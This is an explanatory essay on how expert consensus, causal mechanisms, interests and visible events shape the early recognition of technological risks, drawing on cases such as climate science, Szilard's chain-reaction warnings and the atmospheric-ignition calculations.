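# How expert consensus, causal mechanisms and interests shape the recognition of technological risks before harm occurs

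## What it means to recognise a technological risk before the harm

Societies act on some technological dangers before they cause harm, and on others only after decades of injury. In 1939 and 1940, years before the first atomic explosion, the physicist Leo Szilard pressed colleagues in the United States not to publish their results on nuclear fission, so that German scientists could not use them. Enrico Fermi, the leading experimenter among them, reluctantly held back a measurement on carbon that was relevant to reactor design. The National Academy of Sciences then organised a scheme for withholding sensitive papers, as Loke (2021) recounts in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*. By contrast, companies sold leaded petrol for decades, and the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) counts it among nine hazards for which there was more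 than enough evidence to act much earlier.

### Recognition and the terms around it

A technological risk is recognised when experts and those able to act treat it as real enough to need a response. This takes more than a warning, which everyone else can ignore, or belief, since people can believe in a danger for years without changing what they do. Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making at Harvard, put the difficulty as a question in the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014): "did I not notice or did I notice and not act?" He thought the answer was often somewhere between the two.

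Bazerman and Michael Watkins divided the path from danger to response into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation, a scheme West summarises in *Best In Brief*. Their "recognition" is narrower than the one above because it requires only that a leader be aware of the threat. A minister who reads about a danger but gives it low priority has completed Bazerman and Watkins's first step without recognising the risk in the fuller sense.

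Recognising a risk also does not guarantee an adequate response. British governments recognised the threat of a pandemic and planned for one. But the UK COVID Inquiry, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025), found in 2024 that the planners had concentrated on coping with a disease's impact and not on preventing its spread.

A causal mechanism is a step-by-step account of how a technology would produce the harm, in which someone can check each step. Suppose a bird's nest blocks the flue of an old gas boiler in a rented flat. The boiler burns gas with too little air, the flame gives off carbon monoxide, the carbon monoxide collects in the room, and it takes the place of oxygen in the tenant's blood. A meter on the wall can test whether carbon monoxide is collecting in the room, and a blood sample can test whether it is replacing oxygen in the blood.

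Expert consensus is broad agreement on a stated claim among people with relevant knowledge, reached through evidence rather than pressure or imitation. For example, three heating engineers form a small consensus if each inspects a boiler's flue separately and concludes that the boiler is unsafe. They do not if the others simply sign the first engineer's report, even though the landlord would receive a letter that looks the same.

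The affected parties are the people who would suffer the harm or pay for its prevention: the tenant, the family upstairs, the landlord and the insurer. Their interests are aligned when those who pay for prevention also benefit from it, or at least lose little. An owner who lives in the flat has a reason to pay for the repair because they breathe the air there. A landlord in another city would pay without getting that benefit, and so may want a second opinion.

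A visible event is an accident, measurement or near miss that shows the danger to people who had not accepted the argument that it existed. For example, people may accept that a danger is real after a cheap alarm goes off, even if a year of letters from engineers had not convinced them.

### What becomes of a warning

A warning can end in four ways, depending on whether the danger was real and whether anyone acted in time. People may heed a correct warning, as governments did when they restricted the chemicals that thin the ozone layer. If nobody acts on a correct warning before serious harm occurs, it is a missed warning. Many missed warnings fit what Bazerman and Watkins call a predictable surprise. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* gives their definition: a problem that at least some people know about, that gets worse over time and will probably end in a crisis, but that decision-makers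 fail to prioritise or address quickly enough.

The other two outcomes concern dangers that were absent or very small. If people acted on the warning or widely believed it, it was a false alarm. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists to halt certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create new pathogens, and biologists complied. Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. In the other outcome, people rightly dismissed the warning. Press reports in 1999 raised fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would destroy the Earth. A committee of physicists answered these fears by citing theory and the moon's survival under constant bombardment by cosmic rays, and the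 collider started up the following year.

A false alarm can still have been a good decision. Berg added that his committee had no data to go on and that it was sensible "to choose the prudent approach". Suppose a precaution costs $5 and would prevent a harm costing $100. It is worth taking whenever the chance of harm is above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent it is well worth taking, even though nine times out of ten the harm would not have happened without it. Someone who looks back at many such precautions will find mostly false alarms and may wrongly conclude that the people who took them were timid.

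A false alarm and a warning that people heeded in time look alike afterwards, because in both cases the harm never occurs. Marginal Revolution calls this the prophet's paradox: when people trust a warning and act on it, they later give little credit to whoever raised it. Its example is a critic who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as a predicted disaster that never came, even though an international treaty against the chemicals responsible was one reason it didn't. The year 2000 computer problem passed quietly after years of repairs, and people still argue over whether it was a false alarm. To tell a false alarm from a heeded warning, a historian needs evidence of what would have happened without the response, for instance from places that did nothing or from measurements that continued afterwards.

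In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen reasons that any sufficiently strong argument for an extreme risk from artificial superintelligence will probably change what people do, and so prevent the outcome that would have proved the argument right. But strong evidence does not always change what people do. There was also strong evidence for the hazards in the European Environment Agency's collection, and firms went on selling the products.

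Collections of that kind distort the record in the opposite direction. The European Environment Agency says that most of the cases in its two volumes are "false negatives", its term for early warnings that led to no preventive action, and it added an analysis of false positives to the second volume to fill the gap. If experts issued a hundred warnings, thirty were right, and people heeded twenty of those thirty, a book of disasters would contain only the other ten. Its readers would conclude that warnings are always right and always ignored, even though most of the hundred were wrong and people acted on two thirds of the right ones.

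Famous anecdotes can also mislead. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to the writers Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, objects that the episodes they use, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in 1933, are a "small and likely unrepresentative sample". A larger sample may not exist. AI Impacts searched for occasions on which scientists had considered whether their own research might bring catastrophe, and found five, one of which was AI. With so few cases, an argument about general causes has to rest on what happened in each case, and in what order, rather than on a count of cases.

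### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave a reason to expect early recognition to be rare that does not depend on the quality of the historical record. He made the argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Croy (1996) reconstructs it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harm, people must know that the harm exists or is coming while they can still change the technology. Collingridge thought that one or both of these conditions usually fail. While a technology is young, its makers could alter it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

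His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design or use of cars fairly easily, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the social changes that followed. Today the damage is measurable, but change is hard because people have come to depend on existing technologies, and the technologies depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, and stresses that by the time a technology's effects are known, some groups have developed an interest in keeping it as it is.

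Collingridge recommended corrigibility because he did not think better forecasting would help. Corrigibility means choosing technologies and decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at low cost, while keeping other options open. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some idea of how frequent and how bad the mistakes will be, which is the forecast that Collingridge had ruled out. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have budgeted for monitoring it either. Croy answers that foresight is a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was a new technology in some sense, yet people could predict its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car.

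New technologies often cause harm in ways that are already understood. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits pollutants whose effects in air and lungs chemists already know. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, places most of the major successes in managing environmental, health and safety risks over some forty years in this class. It judges even civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest example of his dilemma, to have been well managed on the whole, despite Chernobyl. The systems were hard to analyse, but a small number of competent operators ran them and engineers could build in several layers of protection.

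So the dilemma describes a tendency, though a fairly strong one. According to the same article, control usually lagged behind the harm even in the successful cases. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. By the article's own account, such catching up works only if nature does not collapse in the meantime, so the record gives little reassurance about a danger that allows no second attempt.

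### Four explanations and how to compare them

Collingridge's two conditions, knowledge and control, help classify the four main explanations of why some risks get an early response. Expert consensus and a causal mechanism fall under knowledge, while aligned interests fall under control. A visible event also provides knowledge, but often after the technology has become harder to change.

The first explanation is expert consensus. Ministers and managers cannot check the science themselves, so they wait to act until people with relevant knowledge agree.

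A rival view emphasises the causal mechanism, because an explanation that outsiders can follow and test may persuade them before most experts have made up their minds. Nielsen points out that Szilard and Albert Einstein went beyond intuition and made detailed claims to President Roosevelt about which materials would split, how the process would run away, and what American institutions should do.

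Others focus on interests and argue that those who would pay for prevention decide how much evidence is enough. They can cite many European Environment Agency examples of businesses ignoring early warnings and manufacturing doubt about the underlying science.

On the last view, arguments persuade few people until something happens. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, observes that public policy often requires evidence of harm before legislators or administrators will act. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that activists used to win support for controls.

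Almost everyone accepts that all four conditions can matter, but views differ on which condition is necessary for a risk to be recognised, which is sufficient, and which merely follows from the others. A single well-documented case can be strong evidence against the first two kinds of claim. Consensus is not necessary if governments acted on a danger while experts were still divided, and it is not sufficient if experts agreed but nobody with power acted. The third kind is harder to test because one condition can produce another, and only the dates can show which came first. For example, experts may agree because they have checked the mechanism, and an accident may turn a hostile industry into a supporter of regulation.

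Recognising a technological risk before harm occurs may not depend mainly on any one condition. Loke compared six attempts by scientists and firms to restrain a risky technology themselves, and judged that no single factor was decisive and that the most successful attempts had all or nearly all of the factors. This is some evidence against the view that one condition is enough, but it is thin. There are only six cases, many of them from biotechnology, Loke calls the general lessons uncertain, and voluntary restraint is narrower than recognition.

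Hindsight can invalidate a comparison of cases, because after the harm there is always a visible event to point to, research has usually explained the mechanism, and experts have had time to agree. Near the end of the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the American naval academy, still said that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nobody could hold that opinion after Hiroshima, and hindsight can lead us to attribute the same certainty to people in 1940. The rule for comparing cases is therefore to record the four conditions as they stood at the date of the first collective response, when a body of experts, a firm or a government, rather than one worried person, first treated the risk as needing action.

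The rule is biased towards the visible-event view. Where people missed a warning, the first response comes after the harm, so the record will almost certainly include a visible event, which then counts as support for that view, perhaps wrongly. In those cases the analysis should also cover the earlier years, to see which conditions already held while nobody acted.

The physicists who began to withhold their papers in 1939 and 1940 are a mixed case under this rule. They had a mechanism in outline but only partial agreement. Their interests were largely aligned, because withholding papers only delayed publication and they feared a German bomb themselves. No explosion had yet shown doubters the danger, though the war had brought the threat closer.

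## The view that expert agreement is what makes a risk recognised

A minister who hears that a gas from cars and power stations will warm the planet cannot check the claim herself. She would have to follow infrared radiation through the atmosphere layer by layer and judge whether a computer model handles clouds properly. It is easier for her to find out whether the people who have studied the question for years agree. If they do, she can give her colleagues that agreement as a reason to act. Anyone who dislikes the cost can reasonably ask her to wait while the experts are still arguing.

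According to the consensus view, most technological dangers gain official recognition through expert agreement. Its supporters add that experts who agree can organise to present their conclusions to the officials who can act on them.

### Why outsiders rely on agreement

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes defends trust in scientific agreement but does not claim that a single scientific method guarantees sound results. Harvard University's *Why Trust Science?*, which describes her book of that name, explains that she thinks scientific claims deserve trust because of the social process by which researchers vet them. Other specialists, some of them rivals, look for mistakes in a claim and come to accept it when they keep failing to find any. Undark's *Why Trust in Science Is Critical* (2019) quotes her description of accepted knowledge as "fundamentally consensual", though the consensus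 is on claims that have "survived critical scrutiny".

The minister is therefore relying on a search for mistakes that she could not have carried out herself. If the search was not thorough, the experts' agreement is weaker evidence. Oreskes accepts this and, according to a review in Technology and Society, thinks that trust in a consensus is a matter of degree and should fall when a scientific community lacks diversity.

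Expert agreement also has to reach people who do not read academic journals. The political scientist Peter Haas described how this happens in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization* (Haas, 1992). He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project that they think will make people better off. They may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists.

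Haas's account starts from the idea that a government facing a technical problem may not know its own interests. For example, a coastal state cannot decide how hard to bargain over a pollutant until it knows whose beaches the pollutant will reach. Officials turn to specialists to interpret the evidence. If the specialists gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their understanding of the problem becomes part of how those bodies routinely work, and one government may then persuade others. Experts can thus change what states want, a possibility that Haas thought many other theorists had ignored.

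The studies in the special issue tested this by comparing policymakers over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where none was. They reported that experts had influenced nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and trade in services. Haas's own study was about ozone-depleting chemicals. But John Ikenberry, who studied the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War, found that experts' agreement could shape policy only in areas removed from political conflict. Haas conceded that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects how far they follow expert advice.

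Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that the idea of epistemic communities has developed little since 1992 and that most researchers have applied it only to groups of scientists, one case at a time. A researcher who studies a single case may well choose one in which the experts mattered, so although such studies are good evidence that experts sometimes bring a risk into policy, they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

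Haas's definition does not require the experts to be right. Shared values and a common project make a group effective inside a ministry, but they might also lead its members to agree regardless of the evidence. An official who wants to know how far to trust their agreement needs a separate test.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose that 11 experts each have a 70 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a new chemical is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(11,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), where C(11,k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of 11. Adding this up for every k from 6 to 11 gives a chance of about 92 per cent that the majority is right. The majority is much more likely to be right than any single expert because at least six experts must be wrong for the majority to be wrong.

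Now suppose that ten of the experts have only read the eleventh's paper and repeat its argument. The group then contains only one independent judgement, so its majority is right 70 per cent of the time. If the 11 instead belong to three schools of four, four and three members, and each school follows its leader, the majority is right whenever at least two leaders are, which is about 78 per cent of the time.

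The gap is far wider when all 11 agree. For an official who starts at even odds, a unanimous verdict should move the odds to about 11,000 to 1 if the experts judged independently, but only to 7 to 3 if they all repeated one argument. But independence does not help if something misleads most of the experts. If each has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 11 independent experts is right about 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

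In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider may infer knowledge from experts' agreement when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The outsider must therefore rule out other explanations. The experts may have been lucky, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Their evidence or their shared prejudices may have misled them systematically. Or they may have agreed for reasons unconnected with the truth, such as protecting their funding.

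Miller proposes three conditions that together make these explanations unlikely, and a group can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Under social calibration, the experts use the same basic concepts and standards of evidence. Miller's doubtful case is a United Nations conference on population in Cairo in 1994, whose consensus document left terms such as "family planning" open to different readings.
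- Apparent consilience requires varied lines of evidence that all seem to support the conclusion, with nobody ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- Social diversity means that the people who agree differ in background, employer, source of money and other things that might bias them.

Miller allows for some dissent within a consensus. If each of 100 scientists is 95 per cent likely to accept a true theory, the chance that all 100 accept it is below 1 per cent, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97 per cent. He therefore counts the view that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus even though a few scientists reject it.

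Miller does not ask for complete independence either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that a guru's disciples add nothing to the guru's opinion. But scientists who divide the work and criticise one another's results also depend on one another, and they usually do better than scientists working alone. If arguing with colleagues raised the accuracy of their shared judgement from 70 to 95 per cent, the group would be more accurate than the 11 experts in the example, who do not confer. Miller concludes that independence matters mainly because people who work separately tend to use different methods and evidence, so he asks for that variety directly.

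In his example of a mistaken consensus, doctors agreed for about thirty years from the mid-1950s that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent researcher had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies earned more from patients who took antacids for years than they could from a single course of antibiotics. As in the 40 per cent example, these biases all pushed the same way, so they did not cancel out, even in a large group. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize. Experts have also wrongly agreed that a technology was safe, as in the 1940 reassurance about chain reactions.

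Miller adds a thought experiment to explain why convergent evidence is not enough. If several kinds of study all found that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and you then learned that tobacco companies had paid for all of them, the companies' money would explain the convergence better than knowledge would. Only agreement that included researchers without such ties would restore your confidence.

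Experts may also announce more agreement than they have. In 1956 a panel of leading geneticists reported to the US National Academy of Sciences on the effects of atomic radiation. John Beatty studied the panel's deliberations in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). According to Dellsén's summary of Beatty's findings in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the panel published a common position on how many mutations a given dose would probably cause, but withheld its members' disagreements about how to calculate the figure and how uncertain it was. According to Miller, the geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise claim radiation safety as their own subject, and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

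*Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty's suggestion that experts who disagree could instead keep the public's confidence by pointing to their record, if it is good. A committee without such a record risks more by showing its disagreements, but outsiders also have more reason to want to see them. When the panel reported, its members agreed that radiation causes mutations but disagreed about the scale of the harm. They knew the mechanism in outline. A government that was testing bombs had an interest in reassuring the public, and fallout from a 1954 test had already made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill.

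The geneticists may have been wrong about what they would have lost through disclosure. Dellsén argues that experts' open disagreement on some questions can be a reason to trust them where they agree, because a group that accepts ill-founded theories probably agrees too easily and so will agree about most things. Suppose the minister is 80 per cent confident that an agreed view rests on good evidence. She then learns that the same experts disagree about related questions, and she believes that 60 per cent of careful groups do so but only 30 per cent of careless ones. By Bayes's theorem, her confidence should rise to about 89 per cent. If she thinks careless groups disagree just as often, her confidence should not change. The argument also fails when the disputes concern an unrelated subject. Disagreement among physicists about God, for example, is no reason to trust them more about physics.

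### How scientists came to agree about climate change

Scientists took most of a century to agree about carbon dioxide and the climate. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. Four years later the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström disagreed. His assistant had sent infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and found that removing about a third of the gas made hardly any difference to how much radiation got through, so Ångström inferred that the carbon dioxide in the air already absorbed nearly all the radiation it could and that adding more would do little. Water vapour also seemed to absorb much of the same radiation. For decades most scientists who considered the question thought Arrhenius had been wrong.

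Both men used very simple models, and Ångström's argument treated the atmosphere as a single slab of gas. In the 1950s physicists with better measurements and early computers could calculate what happens in each layer. The air absorbs radiation from the ground and emits it again, many times, until it reaches a height where the air is thin enough to let it escape into space. Extra carbon dioxide raises that height. The air there is colder and gives off less heat, so the Earth loses less energy than it receives from the sun and warms until the two balance again. Water vapour matters less at these heights because the air is very dry.

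Gilbert Plass used this approach in 1956 and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 3.6°C. Charles David Keeling began measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide continuously in Hawaii in 1958, and within a few years he had shown that it was rising. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a model that also included rising air currents and the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. They estimated that the same doubling would cause a little over 2°C of warming.

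In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences convened nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney to judge whether such results were sound. They compared models from two American groups and looked for any overlooked process that might cancel the warming, but found none. They estimated that doubled carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C, and saw no reason to think the resulting changes would be negligible. The foreword to the Charney report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late, because the oceans would delay the visible warming.

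By Miller's standards this was good evidence but not the best, because the group was small and the models came from only two teams. But the group's members had searched for mistakes, and they could draw on laboratory physics and measurements of the air as well as on the models. Their range also lasted, and the best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C.

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the research for governments. Scientists write its reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates can weaken a sentence, but their approval also adds some of the diversity that Miller wants, because governments that sell oil have approved the summaries despite having strong reasons to object. The IPCC closely fits Haas's account because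 it is a permanent institution through which specialists tell states what the problem is. It published its first assessment in 1990, and two years later governments signed a convention that committed them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate.

Researchers measured the agreement only afterwards. In 2004 Oreskes examined 928 papers on "global climate change" from 1993 to 2003 and found none that disagreed with the consensus that humans are causing the warming, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Do We Ignore the Dire Warnings of Scientists?* (2019). Later studies put agreement in the scientific literature at between 97 and 99.9 per cent. Such counts need some care, because papers that take no position also do not disagree, and papers that rely on the same few datasets are not independent judgements. The case for trusting climate scientists depends more on the variety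 of their evidence than on the percentage.

The order of events also makes it hard to credit agreement alone. Nobody could settle the dispute between Arrhenius and Ångström until scientists could calculate how radiation moves through the layers of the atmosphere, and experts came to agree largely because they had checked that explanation. Someone who thinks that governments responded to the mechanism, and that agreement was a by-product, can cite the same history. If the Charney report counts as the first collective response, that response came in 1979, when specialists agreed that warming would come but not on how much. They could check most steps of the mechanism. Prevention was against the interests of those who produced and burned fossil fuels, and no visible event had yet shown the danger to doubters.

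### Why agreement has not brought a matching response

Governments had recognised the risk of climate change by 1992 at the latest, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Supporters of the consensus view explain this by arguing that politicians answer to voters, many of whom do not know how far the experts agree. If they are right, telling voters about the agreement should help to reduce emissions.

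The gateway belief model is based on this view. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed it in 2015 after an experiment on 1,104 Americans. According to the model, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the climate become more likely to believe it and worry about it, which in turn increases their support for public action. Most of the experiments that followed also used American participants. Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that telling people about the consensus had a moderate effect on their estimates of it (0.56 standard deviations) and a much smaller effect on their own beliefs and worry (0.09 to 0.12). One of them also examined support for public action and found no effect.

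*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) extended this work to 10,527 people on six continents. Before the experiment, participants thought on average that about 85 per cent of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change is happening. The researchers told one group that 97 per cent agree. They told a second group the same thing, and also that 88 per cent of surveyed IPCC authors regard climate change as a crisis. A control group got neither message. The table gives the results for the 97 per cent message. Its last column shows the percentage of the control group that the average person who saw the message would rank above, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, this figure would be 50 per cent.

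| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Share of control group below the average person who saw the message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the consensus | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) | 68% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 52% |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 51% |

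So people learned the fact but changed little else. The message about a crisis added nothing to belief, worry or support. The researchers suggest that 88 per cent agreement may not have been enough, since earlier studies found that even slight dissent among scientists can weaken such messages. If that is right, experts have a practical reason to hide their disagreements, as the geneticists did in 1956.

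The test has limits that could have affected the results in either direction. The researchers recruited through social media, and 68 per cent of the participants had a university degree. Many probably accepted climate change already, so the message had little room to change their views. One short message is also a weak substitute for hearing the same thing for years. The experiment did not fully test the gateway model, because the researchers did not measure all the beliefs beforehand and so could not tell whether a change in one belief led to a change in the next.

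Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, gives a different reason why expert agreement may fail to persuade. He argues that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit the values of their group, a tendency he calls the cultural cognition of risk. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed about 1,500 American adults a fictional author with strong academic credentials and varied the position he took on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. People with egalitarian and communal values were much more likely to call him an expert on climate change when he said the risk was high, while people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were much more likely to do so when he said it was low. If people judge who is an expert by their group's values, each side can sincerely believe that most real experts agree with it.

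The 27-country test is evidence against a strong version of Kahan's view, which would predict that consensus messages backfire among people whose politics clash with them. Participants on the political right, and those who distrusted climate scientists, corrected their estimates of the consensus slightly more than others did, mainly because their estimates started lower. The results are compatible with a milder version, in which someone can accept that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree and still doubt that climate scientists are the people to ask. That doubt is one possible reason why estimates of the consensus moved much further than beliefs.

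Even persuading the whole public might not have closed the gap. By 1992 the governments had accepted that the risk was real, but they still had to decide who would pay to reduce it. Cutting emissions mostly benefits other countries and later generations, while the costs fall on present voters and on fossil fuel firms, some of which paid to cast doubt on the science. Oreskes, who did as much as anyone to document the consensus, no longer seems to expect it to be enough by itself. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 26*, she called climate change "fundamentally a political problem" and said that people would have to fight the fossil fuel industry's political power.

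## The view that a traceable causal mechanism matters most

Experts came to agree about carbon dioxide largely because they had worked out, layer by layer, how the gas warms the Earth. Supporters of the mechanism view think people come to recognize most technological dangers this way. Someone explains how the harm would come about, others test the steps, and the testing leads to agreement.

This view explains how people can recognise a danger that has never occurred. A nuclear bomb that has not been built has no victims to count, but a physicist can break down how it would work into steps, some of which may already have happened in a laboratory. One person can do this long before most physicists agree. A sceptic can then test the steps instead of having to decide whether to trust the physicist. For example, the sceptic can measure how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. If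 there are too few to sustain a chain reaction, the bomb would not work.

### What a mechanism has to establish

Medical researchers have argued for decades about how much a mechanism proves. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before concluding that an exposure causes a disease. They include the strength of the association, whether the exposure came first, and whether larger doses bring more disease. Biological plausibility is also on the list, but Hill thought nobody should insist on it, because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. John Snow linked cholera to contaminated water in the 1850s, about thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible.

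In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism that connects the cause to the effect. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, but no mechanism connects carrying a lighter to the disease. Evidence of a mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. A trial then found that patients on some of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

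A warning about an unprecedented danger cannot meet Russo and Williamson's standard as a whole, because there are no cases to correlate. At best, the people giving the warning can offer both kinds of evidence for each step. They cannot test whether the steps will work in sequence and at full scale without anything else interfering, which is where the drugs for irregular heartbeats failed.

### The chain reaction from 1933 to 1939

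Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, six years before he began pressing his colleagues to keep their results secret. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a nucleus without being pushed away. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two might strike two more nuclei, which would release four, and so on, with energy released each time.

Whether a nuclear chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the average number of further reactions that each reaction causes, which physicists call k. Starting from one reaction, the nth generation contains kⁿ reactions on average. If k is 2, the eightieth generation contains about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. If k is 0.9, one reaction leads to about ten in all before the chain stops.

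In 1933 Szilard could not name an element that would support a growing chain reaction, and few physicists took much interest. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Within months, teams in New York and Paris showed that the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, more than one on average. Szilard, who worked on one of the New York experiments, now had the missing step. His campaign to keep such results secret failed at first because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its neutron count in April 1939.

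In August Szilard drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed. As *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) points out, no laboratory experiment had yet shown that fission could proceed under the conditions of an explosion, so the warning had to rest on the causal steps by which fission could lead to a bomb. Some of the letters to Roosevelt also stressed that Carl von Weizsäcker, a physicist who would know that such a weapon was possible, had close ties to the German government.

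The dates favour the mechanism view. For five years the mechanism was incomplete and hardly anyone acted. Within a year of the discovery that completed it, some physicists were trying to keep their results secret and Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium, although experts had not reached a consensus that a bomb was possible. But war also broke out in 1939. Roosevelt might have paid little attention to a complete mechanism in 1934, when he had less reason to fear a German weapon. The case is good evidence that recognition does not require expert consensus, but weaker evidence that it does not require a motive.

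### Why most scientists saw no danger in 1940

In 1940 *Scientific American* published J. Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", much of which Anders Sandberg quotes in his blog post *Don't Worry*. Harrington described public fears that the uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York, and mentioned that news of fission research from Germany had stopped abruptly for some months in 1939. He also reported a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. The first fissions caused others, but the neutrons were moving too fast to split many more nuclei, and the reaction died away. The French physicists cautioned that this result might hold only for their arrangement, but according to Harrington, most scientists thought it was very likely true in general.

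Sandberg thinks the experiment was sound but the inference from it was not. Evidence that something fails to happen under known conditions cannot rule out a danger if people can change the conditions and the result does not hold under the new ones. Both were true of uranium. Engineers could build a reactor by slowing the neutrons with a moderator such as graphite, because slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235 much more readily. Or they could make a bomb from nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, in which fast neutrons cause enough fissions to sustain the reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, so an experiment with fast neutrons in natural uranium was a poor guide to either.

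Anyone who had written out the steps could have asked which ones depended on the speed of the neutrons and whether an engineer could change that speed. In that respect the mechanism was a better guide than the majority view among scientists. But a mechanism helps only those who can see the evidence for it. Fermi withheld a measurement of carbon, one of the possible moderators. This kept it from German physicists, but also from Harrington's readers, who could have used it to question the reassurance.

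When physicists began to withhold papers in 1939 and 1940, they understood most of the causal mechanism and their interests were largely aligned, but experts had not reached a consensus and no visible event had occurred.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

While planning the bomb, physicists also considered a danger that turned out not to exist. By 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, had raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. The physicists could not test this, because nobody would have survived a positive result. Several of them did the calculations and concluded that it could not happen, as Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview cited in Inside Science's *The Fear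 of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a report of April 1946, after three atomic bombs had exploded. They compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, because the burning can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can fuse and release energy, which heats the air nearby. But hot air also contains loose electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes.

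Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists deliberately overstated the danger. They assumed that every contact between two nuclei at high energy would cause a reaction and that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, a high estimate. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

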